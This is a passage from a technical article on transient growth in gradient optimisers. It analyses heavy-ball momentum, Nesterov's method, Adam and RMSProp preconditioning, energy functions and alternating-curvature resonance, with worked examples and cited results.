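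When the velocity starts at zero, the first step is a plain gradient step, which increases the error if ηλ is greater than 2. But the spectral radius stays below one until ηλ reaches 2(1 + β). So if a direction has curvature λ between 2/η and 2(1 + β)/η, the loss along it rises on the first step even though the eigenvalues guarantee that it eventually decays. With β = 0.9, this interval covers nearly half of the stable range.

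The same calculation applies to a perturbation in the middle of a run. On a quadratic loss, the gap between the perturbed and unperturbed runs follows the same recursion as the error. If the perturbation changes the parameters but not the velocity, the gap starts with zero velocity.

At the upper merging curvature, the error from rest has a simple closed form:

xₜ = (−√β)ᵗ · (1 + (1 + √β)t) · x₀

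At β = 0.9 the spectral radius is 0.949, so the first factor shrinks by about 5% per step, while the second grows linearly, by about 1.95 per step. The error is 2.8 times its starting size after one step, peaks at 13.98 times at steps 18 and 19, and is smaller than at the start from step 101 on. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it peaks at about 195 times its starting value.

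The table gives the peak for other curvatures, all with β = 0.9 and a start from rest.

| ηλ | Spectral radius | κ(V) of the block | Largest error, relative to the start | Step of the peak | Largest excess loss, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 (merging) | 0.949 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.949 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | 0.949 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.949 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2 | 9.6 |
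| 3.7 | 0.949 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4 | 24 |
| 3.79 | 0.949 | 23 | 10.5 | 11 | 111 |
| 3.7974 (merging) | 0.949 | infinite | 14.0 | 18–19 | 195 |
| 3.799 | 0.989 | 48 | 16.0 | 25 | 254 |

The spectral radius is not a useful warning here. It is the same for a direction whose loss never rises and for one whose loss rises 195-fold, and it starts to change only in the last 0.07% before the limit.

κ(V) does little better. It is infinite at both merging curvatures, but from rest the error grows 14-fold at one and not at all at the other. Between the last two rows it falls from infinity to 48 while the growth increases. At the limit itself, the eigenvalues are −1 and −0.9, and the size of the error climbs towards 19 times its starting value and stays there.

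Growth from rest also occurs outside the window. With β = 0.9 and ηλ between about 1.13 and 1.77, the second step ends slightly farther from the minimum than the starting point. After that step, the error is at most 1.10 times its starting value and the loss at most 1.22 times.

### Settings tuned for speed

With several curvatures, the usual way to choose η and β is to minimise the largest spectral radius among the blocks. The optimum puts the smallest curvature exactly at the lower merging value and the largest exactly at the upper one. Every block then has spectral radius √β, and

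√β = (√R − 1)/(√R + 1)

where R is the curvature ratio. Plain gradient descent at its own best step size has the same formula with R in place of √R, so momentum is much faster when R is large. The cost is that both extreme directions have defective blocks.

Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak call this growth the peak effect in *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (2018). They prove that with these settings the error can grow by a factor of at least √R/(2e), and they identify two kinds of initial condition that cause it. One is a start from rest along the steepest direction, and the other is a start along the flattest direction with the first two positions on opposite sides of the minimum. The second kind needs a large initial velocity, which carries the parameters a long way along the nearly flat direction before the weak gradient turns them back.

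Mohammadi and colleagues then calculated the worst case exactly. They divide the error at step t by the joint length of the first two errors, √(x₀² + x₁²), and maximise over all starting pairs. With ρ for the spectral radius, the result is

√( (t − 1)²ρ²ᵗ + t²ρ²ᵗ⁻² )

The factors t − 1 and t come from the repeated eigenvalue, as in the defective matrix D earlier. Since ρ is about 1 − 2/√R when R is large, the peak and the time to reach it grow in proportion to √R. For R = 10,000, the heavy-ball peak is between 25.2 and 26.8 according to the paper's bounds, and occurs close to step 50. The formula gives a peak of 26.0.

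Starting from rest along the steepest direction attains this worst case. Measured against the starting distance, with the initial position counted once instead of twice, the growth is about 37-fold, which is √2 times larger. For large R, this growth is approximately √R/e, twice the lower bound that Danilova and colleagues proved. The same formula gives the figure for β = 0.9, the fastest setting for a curvature ratio of about 1,440, since the square root of that ratio is 38 and 38/e is 14. At β = 0.99, the growth is 146-fold and peaks around step 200.

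Growth takes the same form in methods other than momentum. Ariq and Wiest (2026), in *Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods*, study pairs of gradient methods in which a leader's position affects a follower's but not vice versa. If both shrink by a factor of at most γ per step and the coupling has strength at most c, the worst possible matrix after t steps has ctγᵗ⁻¹ off the diagonal, in any number of dimensions. The result applies to the heavy-ball block at either merging curvature because a rotation puts the block in this form, with γ = √β and c = 1 + β. For β = 0.9, the worst case over all starting points is 14.0.

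Ariq and Wiest also prove that no formula based only on eigenvalues can predict the growth, by comparing two matrices with identical eigenvalues, only one of which has coupling. For their worst-case matrices, they find that the Kreiss constant approaches about two-thirds of the peak when the decay is slow. The constant is therefore a good estimate of the peak for a single block, whereas for a matrix the size of a network it allows a huge range of possible peaks.

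Danilova and Malinovsky (2021) remark in *Averaged Heavy-Ball Method* that practitioners rarely use the rate-optimal values, so the growth is usually milder. This is reasonable for quadratic problems with fixed curvature, but less reassuring for neural networks. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness also tends to rise to the optimiser's stability limit in full-batch training with momentum, so a run can reach curvatures where the growth is large even if nobody chose them.

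### Why Nesterov's method does not grow from rest

Nesterov's accelerated method, published in 1983, changes one detail of heavy ball. It first moves the parameters along by the momentum term and then computes the gradient at the new point. On a quadratic loss the equation for the eigenvalues becomes

μ² − (1 + β)(1 − ηλ)μ + β(1 − ηλ) = 0

The product of the eigenvalues is now β(1 − ηλ) instead of β, so a steep direction retains less of its past motion. The stability limit is also lower, at ηλ = (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β), which is about 1.36 for β = 0.9 and below 2 for every positive β. The window therefore does not exist, because any first step large enough to overshoot to a larger error would already be unstable.

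The other half of the explanation concerns the sign of the repeated eigenvalue. At a merging curvature, the error after t steps of the recursion is

(1 − t)μᵗ x₀ + tμᵗ⁻¹ x₁

Starting from rest means x₀ = x₁ in this notation. If μ is positive, the two terms have opposite signs and almost cancel, and what remains decays steadily. If μ is negative, μᵗ and μᵗ⁻¹ have opposite signs, so the two terms add. When both methods are at their fastest settings, heavy ball has a positive repeated eigenvalue for the smallest curvature and a negative one for the largest, while Nesterov's method has only the positive one.

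Mohammadi and colleagues prove that with these settings Nesterov's method, started from rest on any quadratic loss, never gets farther from the minimum than where it started. Their proof bounds each direction separately, so the loss cannot exceed its starting value either. The guarantee fails if the first two positions are on opposite sides of the minimum, and Nesterov's method then has a higher peak than heavy ball. For R = 10,000, its peak is between 44.0 and 45.6 and occurs between steps 85 and 88.

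The exact calculation also depends on the loss being quadratic. The curvature of a more general strongly convex loss can vary from place to place, but it always lies between two positive bounds, whose ratio we call R. For Nesterov's method with its conventional settings, Mohammadi and colleagues show that the worst-case growth over all such losses and all starting conditions is at least √2(√R − 1)²/(e√R) and at most √(3R + 4R/(R − 1)). With R = 10,000, these bounds are 51 and 173. For large R they differ by a factor of about 3.3, so the worst-case growth still scales as √R, but the exact constant is still unknown. For starts from rest, Nesterov had already proved an upper bound of √(R + 1).

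Abdelsamed, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis of the Transient Behaviour of Optimization Algorithms*, computed tight worst-case bounds for a fixed number of steps. They found that on this wider class of losses, Nesterov's method can end up farther from the minimum after a few steps, even when it starts from rest. They also designed a method that varies its coefficients from step to step and guarantees a smaller error after any prescribed number of steps.

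### Energy functions

A rolling ball can climb a slope only by using up kinetic energy. Danilova and colleagues turned this into a theorem about heavy ball. Let sₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁ be the last step, and let λ_max be the largest curvature the loss has anywhere. Their energy is

Vₜ = excess loss + (1 − ηλ_max)/(2η) · ‖sₜ‖²

They prove that Vₜ never rises if ηλ_max < 1 and β ≤ √(1 − ηλ_max). The loss need not be quadratic, or even convex.

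The proof is short. For any loss with curvature at most λ_max, a step s raises the loss by at most ∇L·s + ½λ_max‖s‖². Add the new velocity term, and the coefficient of ‖s‖² becomes exactly 1/(2η). Now substitute the heavy-ball step, s = −η∇L + βsₜ. The terms containing ∇L·sₜ cancel, which leaves

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ excess loss at step t + β²/(2η) · ‖sₜ‖² − (η/2)‖∇L‖²

The right-hand side is at most Vₜ as long as β² ≤ 1 − ηλ_max.

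When training starts from rest, the velocity term is zero, so V starts equal to the excess loss and the loss can never exceed its starting value. This holds for every setting that meets the conditions, on a network as well as on a quadratic. But the conditions are strict. With β = 0.9 they require ηλ_max ≤ 0.19, one-twentieth of the stability limit, and with β = 0.99 they require ηλ_max ≤ 0.0199. The theorem therefore does not apply to a run at the edge of stability. It is also very conservative for quadratics, where growth from rest with β = 0.9 does not begin until ηλ is about 1.13.

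Even when the conditions hold, the loss can rise and fall, provided it stays below its starting value. If a run already has velocity, its loss can increase by up to the size of the velocity term. Two nearby runs can also move apart on a loss that isn't quadratic, because the theorem bounds each run's loss, not the gap between them. The theorem also assumes that every step uses the same loss, which isn't true of training with random batches.

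A better energy function covers the whole stable range on a quadratic. Orvieto (2023), in *An Accelerated Lyapunov Function for Polyak's Heavy-Ball on Convex Quadratics*, started from a frictionless pendulum. When a standard scheme simulates the pendulum in discrete steps, the usual total energy fluctuates slightly, but adding a small term that multiplies velocity by gradient gives a sum that is exactly constant. Orvieto used this corrected energy to derive one for a version of heavy ball with gradually increasing momentum.

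Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Initialization Guarantees for the Heavy-Ball Method*, give the counterpart for fixed momentum:

E = excess loss + (1 + β)/(4η) · ‖sₜ‖² − ½ sₜ·∇L

On a quadratic loss, E changes at each step by −(1 − β)/(4η) · ‖sₜ + sₜ₊₁‖², so it never increases. Below the stability limit, E is positive for every nonzero state, so its square root is a norm in which heavy ball has no transient growth. Unlike the eigenvector norm, this norm does not diverge when eigenvectors merge.

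Completing the square in E gives a useful limit on how far the loss can rise from rest along a direction of curvature λ:

largest excess loss ≤ starting excess loss / (1 − λ/λ_limit), where λ_limit = 2(1 + β)/η

For β = 0.9 and ηλ = 3.5, the upper bound on growth is 12.7-fold and the actual peak is 9.6-fold. At ηλ = 3.7, the bound is 38-fold and the peak is 24-fold. The bound becomes loose very close to the stability limit. At the upper merging curvature, it is 1,443-fold, while the peak is 195-fold.

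The formula holds for every β and shows that large growth occurs only near the stability limit. Starting from rest, the loss can rise tenfold only if the curvature exceeds 90% of the limit, and a hundredfold only if it exceeds 99%. The ratio of the measured sharpness to the limit, 2(1 + β)/η, therefore indicates the risk of large growth even though the spectral radius does not, and calculating it requires no eigenvectors.

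This also makes transient growth hard to distinguish from ordinary instability in an experiment. If the loss spikes when the sharpness is at 99.9% of the stability limit, a 0.1% error in measuring the sharpness is enough to mistake one for the other.

### When the curvature varies

On a quadratic loss, the growth always ends in decay. If the curvature changes with position, decay is not guaranteed, even when every curvature the run could encounter passes the eigenvalue test. Liu and colleagues construct smooth, strongly convex losses in one dimension on which the heavy-ball method cycles forever among a few points.

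This can happen because the change in their energy E at each step gains an extra term when the curvature varies, and that term can be positive. Friction removes energy at a rate proportional to 1 − β, so with strong momentum even a slight variation in curvature can add back as much energy as friction removes. The variation matters less near the minimum, where the run converges. Liu and colleagues prove that the radius of the region in which convergence is guaranteed is proportional to (1 − β) divided by the maximum rate at which the curvature changes, and that no guarantee covering all such losses can improve on this scaling.

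Liu and colleagues ran heavy ball with η = 1 and β = 0.95 on a loss with curvatures between 1 and 3.5, below the stability limit of 3.9. Of 10,201 starting states on a grid, 2,643 led to the minimum and 7,558 to a cycle through three points. In a second test, 83 of 101 runs that started from rest ended in the cycle. All 101 converged when they first took one to four steps of plain gradient descent, which brought the parameters inside the region where convergence is guaranteed, and then switched to heavy ball with zero velocity. Plain gradient descent alone also converged from all 101 positions, with a median of 15 gradient evaluations, compared with 426 for the combination.

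The pattern resembles the two-variable model of turbulence, because small disturbances die out and larger ones persist. But here the changing curvature sustains the cycle by adding energy at the right moments, and non-normal growth could at most help a disturbance leave the safe region. The example is also artificial, since Liu and colleagues designed the loss to produce the cycle.

### Averaging and restarts

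One proposed remedy is to run heavy ball as usual but report the average of all positions so far, so that overshoots on opposite sides of the minimum partly cancel. Danilova and Malinovsky prove that, for a quadratic with one curvature well below the rest and a particular start from rest, no coordinate of the average exceeds twice its starting value. Without averaging, heavy ball at its fastest setting can exceed its starting value by a factor of at least √R/(2e) from the same start.

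The comparison overstates the benefit of averaging because the two methods use different settings. The averaged method has a step size of 1/λ_max, about a quarter of the rate-optimal one when R is large. At that step size, ηλ is at most 1, so the steepest direction is outside the window and doesn't grow from rest even without averaging. A second theorem in the same paper, which covers arbitrary starts, also shows that much of the gain comes from the settings. Its guaranteed reduction holds for heavy ball with or without averaging, and is about fifteenfold in an example with R = 10⁸ and β ≈ 0.96.

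Standard restarts set the velocity to zero whenever the loss rises or the last step pointed uphill according to the gradient. Danilova and colleagues object that a rising loss is normal for momentum and doesn't prove anything is wrong. They propose watching the energy V instead. If V rises, the assumed value of λ_max must be too low, so their algorithm doubles it and chooses a smaller step size and momentum accordingly.

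*Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods for Multiobjective Optimization over Probability Measures* (2026) provides a direct test, though in a specialised setting with several objectives and a probability distribution as the unknown. The plain accelerated methods overshot, and at worst their overall measure of error rose by 1.3 and 2.6 orders of magnitude during a run. Versions that rejected any step that raised an objective had no such rises, but they could be slower, because rejecting a step doesn't remove the momentum that caused it. In one case the plain method needed 34 iterations, the version with rejection needed 89, and a version that also reset the momentum needed 49.

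## Exact calculation: Adam-type scaling of the gradient

Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for every parameter. At each step it updates two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square, both entry by entry:

mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

sₜ₊₁ = β₂sₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηM⁻¹mₜ₊₁, where M = diag(√sₜ₊₁ + ε)

The diagonal matrix M is the preconditioner. Each of its entries is roughly the recent size of one parameter's gradient, so parameters with small gradients take relatively large steps. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. With the usual β₂ = 0.999, s averages over about a thousand steps, so M tends to change slowly, and the standard approximation holds it fixed. If we also drop momentum by setting β₁ = 0, which turns Adam into an optimiser named RMSProp, the update matrix is

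J = I − ηM⁻¹H

M and H are both symmetric, but their product usually isn't.

### When the update matrix is normal

Ghosh states that J is normal if and only if M and H commute. The (i, j) entry of HM − MH is Hᵢⱼ(Mⱼ − Mᵢ), where Mᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of M. The two matrices therefore commute only if the Hessian entry is zero for every pair of parameters with different scales. That is very unlikely in a real network, so J is non-normal in practice.

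The result is correct, but the printed proof does not establish it. Normality requires M⁻¹H²M⁻¹ = HM⁻²H. Multiplying on the left and right by M gives H² = (MHM⁻¹)(M⁻¹HM), whereas Ghosh has (MHM⁻¹)² on the right-hand side. Ghosh then asserts that the printed equation holds only when H and M commute, which is also wrong. If H swaps two coordinates, H² is the identity and the printed equation holds for every M, including M = diag(1, 2), which does not commute with H.

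A sound proof starts from the identity

M^(1/2) J M^(−1/2) = I − ηM^(−1/2)HM^(−1/2)

The right-hand side is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues as J, so J's eigenvalues are real. If J is also normal, it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and any matrix with real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors is symmetric. J can only be symmetric if M⁻¹H = HM⁻¹, and multiplying by M on both sides gives HM = MH. Conversely, if M and H commute, M⁻¹H is symmetric, so J is symmetric and therefore normal.

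### Rescaling the parameters

The identity in the proof describes a change of units. Let y = M^(1/2)θ, which measures each parameter in units that depend on its entry in M. In these coordinates the method is plain gradient descent on the same loss, and its Hessian is

Ĥ = M^(−1/2)HM^(−1/2)

This is the preconditioned Hessian, which has the same eigenvalues as M⁻¹H. Bai and colleagues use the same change of coordinates to show that M⁻¹H has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors.

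J therefore also has a full set of eigenvectors, whatever the Hessian, so it is never defective and has no exceptional points. Ghosh treats exceptional points of J as rare but possible, and interprets an isolated peak in κ(V), about 141 near step 400 of an Adam run, as a near miss with one. But κ(V) can reach 141 without any eigenvectors being about to merge if the largest entry of M is 20,000 times the smallest.

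The change of units also limits how far a perturbation can grow. Write S for the symmetric matrix I − ηĤ. Then Jᵗ = M^(−1/2)SᵗM^(1/2), and since the norm of Sᵗ is ρ(J)ᵗ,

‖Jᵗ‖ ≤ √(largest entry of M / smallest entry of M) · ρ(J)ᵗ

The square root can be large. If typical gradients are 10⁻² for one parameter and 10⁻⁶ for another, the bound allows nearly 100-fold growth in ordinary parameter distance.

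### The loss falls anyway

None of this growth can raise a quadratic loss while the spectral radius is below one. To prove it, use H^(1/2) to change coordinates instead of M^(1/2). A spectral radius below one requires every eigenvalue of ηĤ to lie between 0 and 2, so H is positive definite and has an invertible square root. For a displacement δ from the minimum, the squared length of H^(1/2)δ is δᵀHδ, which is exactly twice the excess loss. In these coordinates J becomes

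H^(1/2)JH^(−1/2) = I − ηH^(1/2)M⁻¹H^(1/2)

This matrix is also symmetric and also has J's eigenvalues, so its norm is ρ(J). It follows that

excess loss after the step ≤ ρ(J)² · excess loss before the step

The coordinates depend on H but not on M, so if M changes between steps while H stays fixed, the inequality still applies at each step with that step's J. The loss is the same function throughout, so it falls at every step where ρ(J) is below one, however erratically M changes. The result therefore covers RMSProp on a quadratic loss when M updates during training, as well as when M is frozen.

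This guarantee may not hold when the matrix changes between steps. *Local Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimizers* (Bock and Weiß, 2021) points out that a norm in which one matrix shrinks every perturbation may not work for the next matrix. Without momentum, the square root of the excess loss is a norm that works for all the matrices.

Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, give an exact version for any twice-differentiable loss, again without momentum:

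change in loss = (η/2) · gᵀM⁻¹g · (W − 2)

W = η · gᵀM⁻¹H̄M⁻¹g / gᵀM⁻¹g

H̄ is a weighted average of the Hessian along the step. The factor gᵀM⁻¹g is positive unless the gradient is zero, so the loss rises if and only if W exceeds 2. W is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of ηM^(−1/2)H̄M^(−1/2), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The criterion does not depend on the angles between J's eigenvectors.

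Ghosh conjectures that large enough transient growth in the linearised dynamics appears as loss spikes. For Adam-type scaling without momentum, this cannot happen within the quadratic approximation. The growth could contribute to a spike only by moving the parameters to a region with different curvature.

### A worked example

Take η = 1 and

```
M = | 1    0    |        H = | 1     0.08 |
    | 0    0.01 |            | 0.08  0.01 |
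```

The preconditioner is useful here. The curvatures of H are about 1.006 and 0.0036, a ratio of 281, while those of Ĥ are 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 9. The update matrix is

```
J = |  0    −0.08 |
    | −8     0    |
```

with eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.8. Start at distance 1 from the minimum, at (1, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0.08), and dividing by M turns it into (1, 8), so the step lands on (0, −8). The parameters are now eight times as far from the minimum, but the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.32 because the curvature along the second parameter is only 0.01.

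| Step | Parameter error | Distance from minimum | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0, −8) | 8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | (0.64, 0) | 0.64 | 0.205 |
| 3 | (0, −5.12) | 5.12 | 0.131 |
| 4 | (0.41, 0) | 0.41 | 0.084 |
| 9 | (0, −1.34) | 1.34 | 0.009 |
| 10 | (0.11, 0) | 0.11 | 0.006 |

The distance keeps returning to values above 1 until step 9, while the loss drops by 36% at every step. In the first step, the distance grows by as much as the bound permits, since √(1/0.01) · 0.8 = 8. Someone who monitored only the distance travelled, or κ(V) = 10, would see a warning sign even though the run is converging quickly.

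On a real network, the curvature could be very different after a move of eight units, and W would then include that curvature through H̄.

### Putting momentum back

With momentum, a perturbation has a parameter part δθ and a part δm in the averaged gradient. Fong and Yang rescale the first by M^(1/2) and the second by M^(−1/2). The problem then splits along the eigenvectors of Ĥ, and for each eigenvalue σ the update matrix has the block

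```
| 1 − η(1 − β₁)σ    −ηβ₁ |
|   (1 − β₁)σ         β₁  |
```

Its eigenvalues are those of heavy ball with η(1 − β₁)σ in place of ηλ. The factor 1 − β₁ appears because Adam averages past gradients, while heavy ball adds them up. Heavy ball is stable for ηλ below 2(1 + β), so Adam with M frozen is stable for

ησ < 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

which is 38 when β₁ = 0.9. Early in training the limit is tighter, because Adam normally divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ to correct for starting at zero. If we freeze this correction as well, the limit is 3.8 at the first step and within 1% of 38 from step 44 on.

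Momentum also makes defective matrices possible again. For β₁ = 0.9, eigenvectors of the joint matrix for θ and m merge at ησ ≈ 0.026 and ησ ≈ 37.97. These are exceptional points, which cannot occur in the smaller J.

In the rescaled coordinates the excess loss is ½yᵀĤy, so its growth from rest is the heavy-ball growth calculated earlier, and the spread of M's entries adds nothing to it. The spread does affect the distance in the original parameters, which can grow by up to the heavy-ball factor times √(largest entry of M / smallest entry of M).

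The worked example shows both effects if we add momentum with β₁ = 0.9 and raise η to about 21.1, which puts the larger eigenvalue of Ĥ exactly at the upper merging value. If we start from (1, 0) with m = 0, the parameter error grows 72-fold by step 19. The loss also rises, from 0.5 to about 88. Without momentum, the loss fell at every step, but at a far smaller η. At η = 21.1, RMSProp with the same frozen M would diverge.

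Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues tested the limit on neural networks in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). They took s from the middle of an Adam run on CIFAR-10 and retrained the network from scratch with s fixed. The preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ, rose to 38/η and stayed there. It settled at the same level with real Adam in full-batch training, even with β₂ as low as 0.9, where M adapts much faster. With random batches it typically stayed lower, especially when the batches were small. *Taming Curvature* (2026) adopts the figure of 38 as the stability limit for training transformers.

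In Ghosh's Adam run with β₁ = 0.9, the spectral radius of the momentum-free J rose from about 1 to 33 over 600 steps, although the loss was below 0.01 from step 50. Ghosh attributes the mismatch to M changing too fast for the frozen approximation. A simpler explanation may be that J leaves out momentum. If the largest eigenvalue in absolute value comes from positive curvature, a spectral radius of 33 means ησ is about 34, which is far above the limit of 2 without momentum but below the limit of 38 for the optimiser Ghosh actually ran.

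### What the frozen approximation leaves out

The inequality for the loss uses only the current step's M, so it holds whether or not M is frozen. The growth of a perturbation does depend on freezing, because two copies of a run with slightly different parameters have different gradients and therefore different M.

Bock and Weiß linearise the full state, (m, s, θ). A perturbation of s evolves as

δsₜ₊₁ = β₂ δsₜ + 2(1 − β₂) diag(g) H δθₜ

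The last term is first order in δθ. It vanishes for every δθ only if diag(g)H is zero, which holds where the gradient is zero. Ghosh writes that changes in the second moment enter only at second order, but this is not true in general during training. The factor 1 − β₂ makes the term small at any one step, but its contributions accumulate in s over many steps.

At an exact minimum, the frozen calculation is correct. The gradient is zero, s decays to zero, and M becomes εI, which commutes with every H, so the scaling no longer makes the matrix non-normal. Bock and Weiß prove that Adam converges from nearby points if η(1 − β₁)λ/ε is below 2(1 + β₁) for every curvature λ at the minimum. This is the earlier limit of 38 with M = εI. *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2025) proves that Adam, started close enough to a minimum, can match the exponential rate of gradient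 descent with momentum. But Bock and Weiß's condition is extremely strict at common settings. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the sharpness must be below 0.00038, whereas the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier reached 200 under gradient descent.

Where the condition fails, the outcome depends on how M changes. The frozen approximation predicts that the swings grow without bound once ησ passes the limit. But larger swings produce larger gradients, which raise s and M and bring ησ back down. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes this feedback for RMSProp. On a one-parameter quadratic with curvature λ and ε = 0, the swings can hold steady at a distance of η/2 on either side of the minimum. There √s equals ηλ/2, so ηλ/√s is exactly 2 and each step lands on the mirror-image point. Cohen and colleagues saw the feedback in networks. Under real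 Adam, the sharpness of H itself kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off. With M frozen, the sharpness of H mostly stopped rising too.

A one-parameter calculation shows how much the feedback changes the response to perturbations. Take RMSProp in its steady oscillation with ε = 0. The frozen update matrix is the single number −1, so a perturbation of the parameter never grows or shrinks. Now let s respond as well. If p is the relative change in the size of the swing and r the relative change in s, linearising gives

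rₜ₊₁ = β₂rₜ + 2(1 − β₂)pₜ

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − rₜ₊₁

The eigenvalues of this system are complex for β₂ = 0.999, with absolute value √β₂, or about 0.9995, so perturbations spiral slowly inwards, but they can grow first. If s rises by 0.1%, the swing is about 2.2% smaller 35 steps later and about 2.1% larger than normal around step 105. The loss is proportional to the square of the swing, so its relative change is twice as large. This non-normal growth shows in the loss, but the frozen matrix does not capture it at all. The growth doesn't contradict the guarantee of a falling loss, because the guarantee requires a frozen spectral radius below one, and here the radius is one on average.

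With momentum, M's response to the gradient can also suppress growth. Suppose Adam runs on a one-parameter quadratic with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, zero initial momentum and no bias correction. Let s start at the square of the initial gradient, and choose η so that ησ starts at the upper merging value. If M is frozen, the error grows 14-fold, as calculated earlier, and the loss grows 195-fold. If s updates normally, the error peaks at step 4 at 6.3 times its initial size, and the loss peaks at 40 times its initial value. By then s has risen by only 6%, but growth this close to the stability limit is very sensitive to small changes in M.

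Bai and colleagues justify freezing M by arguing that s changes slowly compared with the gradient when β₂ = 0.999. They also found that on the loss ½θ², the ratio η/√s (with s corrected for starting at zero) reached nearly 38 just before each loss spike, whatever the learning rate. The frozen limit can therefore mark the onset of instability accurately, but it is less reliable afterwards because s can change quickly once the gradient is large. At β₂ = 0.999, a gradient about 32 times √s doubles s in one step.

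Fong and Yang prove that the frozen test can fail in both directions when momentum is present. Some specially chosen starting states converge even though ησ stays above the limit throughout, because their position and momentum are in a combination that shrinks. With ε = 0, β₁ at least √2 − 1 and β₂ no larger than β₁², some orbits repeat every four steps instead of converging, even though ησ is below the limit at every step. The usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, don't satisfy the condition on β₂, since 0.999 is well above β₁² = 0.81. But the orbits show that a guarantee for RMSProp, that the loss falls whenever every frozen spectral radius is below one, does not extend to Adam with momentum.

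## Calculation and proof: when the update matrix changes from step to step

A run can pass the eigenvalue test at every step and still fail to converge, as with Adam's repeating orbits. Because the update matrix changes with the parameters and the batch, t steps of training multiply a small perturbation by the product JₜJₜ₋₁…J₁, and the eigenvalues of a product are not determined by the eigenvalues of its factors.

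If the matrices are symmetric, the eigenvalues of each matrix are still enough to guarantee decay, because each matrix's norm equals its spectral radius. For example, if every spectral radius is below 0.95, every perturbation shrinks by at least 5% at each step, whatever the order of the matrices. Switching among batches therefore cannot destabilise plain gradient descent while every batch's curvatures lie strictly between 0 and 2/η.

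A non-normal matrix with a spectral radius below one can lengthen some perturbations before they decay. If the matrix changes in the meantime, the new matrix may lengthen them again. Growth that would be temporary under either matrix alone can then continue indefinitely.

### Momentum with alternating curvature

Take momentum with β = 0.9 along one direction, and let ηλ alternate between 2.1 and 1.7. Both values are far below the stability limit of 3.8. With two successive positions as the state, the blocks are

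```
J₁ = | −0.2   −0.9 |        J₂ = | 0.2   −0.9 |
     |  1      0   |             | 1      0   |
```

and each has spectral radius √0.9, or 0.949. Their product is

```
J₂J₁ = | −0.94   −0.18 |
       | −0.2    −0.9  |
```

with eigenvalues of about −1.11 and −0.73. Along one direction, each pair of steps flips the sign of the perturbation and makes it 11% longer.

By contrast, plain gradient descent fails the eigenvalue test at ηλ = 2.1, where its factor is −1.1, but the error still shrinks. The factor at ηλ = 1.7 is −0.7, so each pair of steps multiplies the error by 0.77. The table shows the error when starting from rest, with the higher-curvature step first.

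| Step | Momentum, ηλ alternating | Momentum, ηλ = 1.9 throughout | Gradient descent, ηλ alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.10 | −0.90 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −1.12 | −0.90 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.81 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 2.93 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 196 | 0.005 | 0.000002 |

The cause is parametric resonance. At a constant ηλ of 1.9, the error oscillates once every four steps, while the alternating curvature repeats every two. The higher curvature therefore always applies just before the parameters swing back across the minimum, and it pulls them harder. The lower curvature applies just after they have crossed, so it brakes them less. A child on a swing gains height in a similar way, by standing and squatting twice per swing.

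How much does the curvature have to vary? Let a and b be the two values of ηλ. The two-step product has determinant β² and trace (1 + β − a)(1 + β − b) − 2β, and one of its eigenvalues passes −1 when one plus the trace plus the determinant equals zero. If a and b are both below the stability limit, the alternation is therefore unstable exactly when

(a − (1 + β)) · ((1 + β) − b) > (1 − β)²

With β = 0.9, an alternation of more than 0.1 (about 5%) on either side of 1.9 satisfies the inequality. With β = 0.99, more than 0.5% is enough. Without momentum, no two stable curvatures can satisfy the inequality.

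None of the earlier warning signs would reveal this instability. The eigenvector condition number is only 1.13 for both blocks, and repeating either block alone never lengthens a perturbation by more than 7%. The higher curvature is 55% of the stability limit, and a fixed curvature at that level causes at most slight growth from rest.

Adam-type scaling can produce the same effect without momentum. The change of units described earlier makes every update matrix symmetric if the preconditioner M stays fixed, and the guarantee of a falling loss holds if the Hessian does. When both change, neither argument applies. Take the earlier worked example, whose update matrix has eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.8, and exchange the roles of the two parameters at every second step, in both M and H. Every matrix still has spectral radius 0.8, but the two-step product is

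```
| 0    −8 |   |  0   −0.08 |     | 64   0      |
| −0.08  0 | · | −8    0    |  =  |  0   0.0064 |
```

and one coordinate grows 64-fold per pair of steps. This is an extreme case, because the scales of the two parameters change a hundredfold at each step, whereas M usually changes slowly.

### Tests that do apply

The counterpart of the spectral radius for a set of matrices is the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth per step that any ordering of them can sustain. Lee (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Heavy-Ball Q-Value Iteration*, uses it for a reinforcement-learning method whose matrix switches as it runs. The definition is

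joint spectral radius = limit, as k → ∞, of the largest ‖Jₖ…J₁‖^(1/k)

where each factor can be any matrix in the set. If this number is below one, every sequence decays exponentially. For the two momentum blocks it is at least √1.111, or 1.054, because simple alternation already grows that fast.

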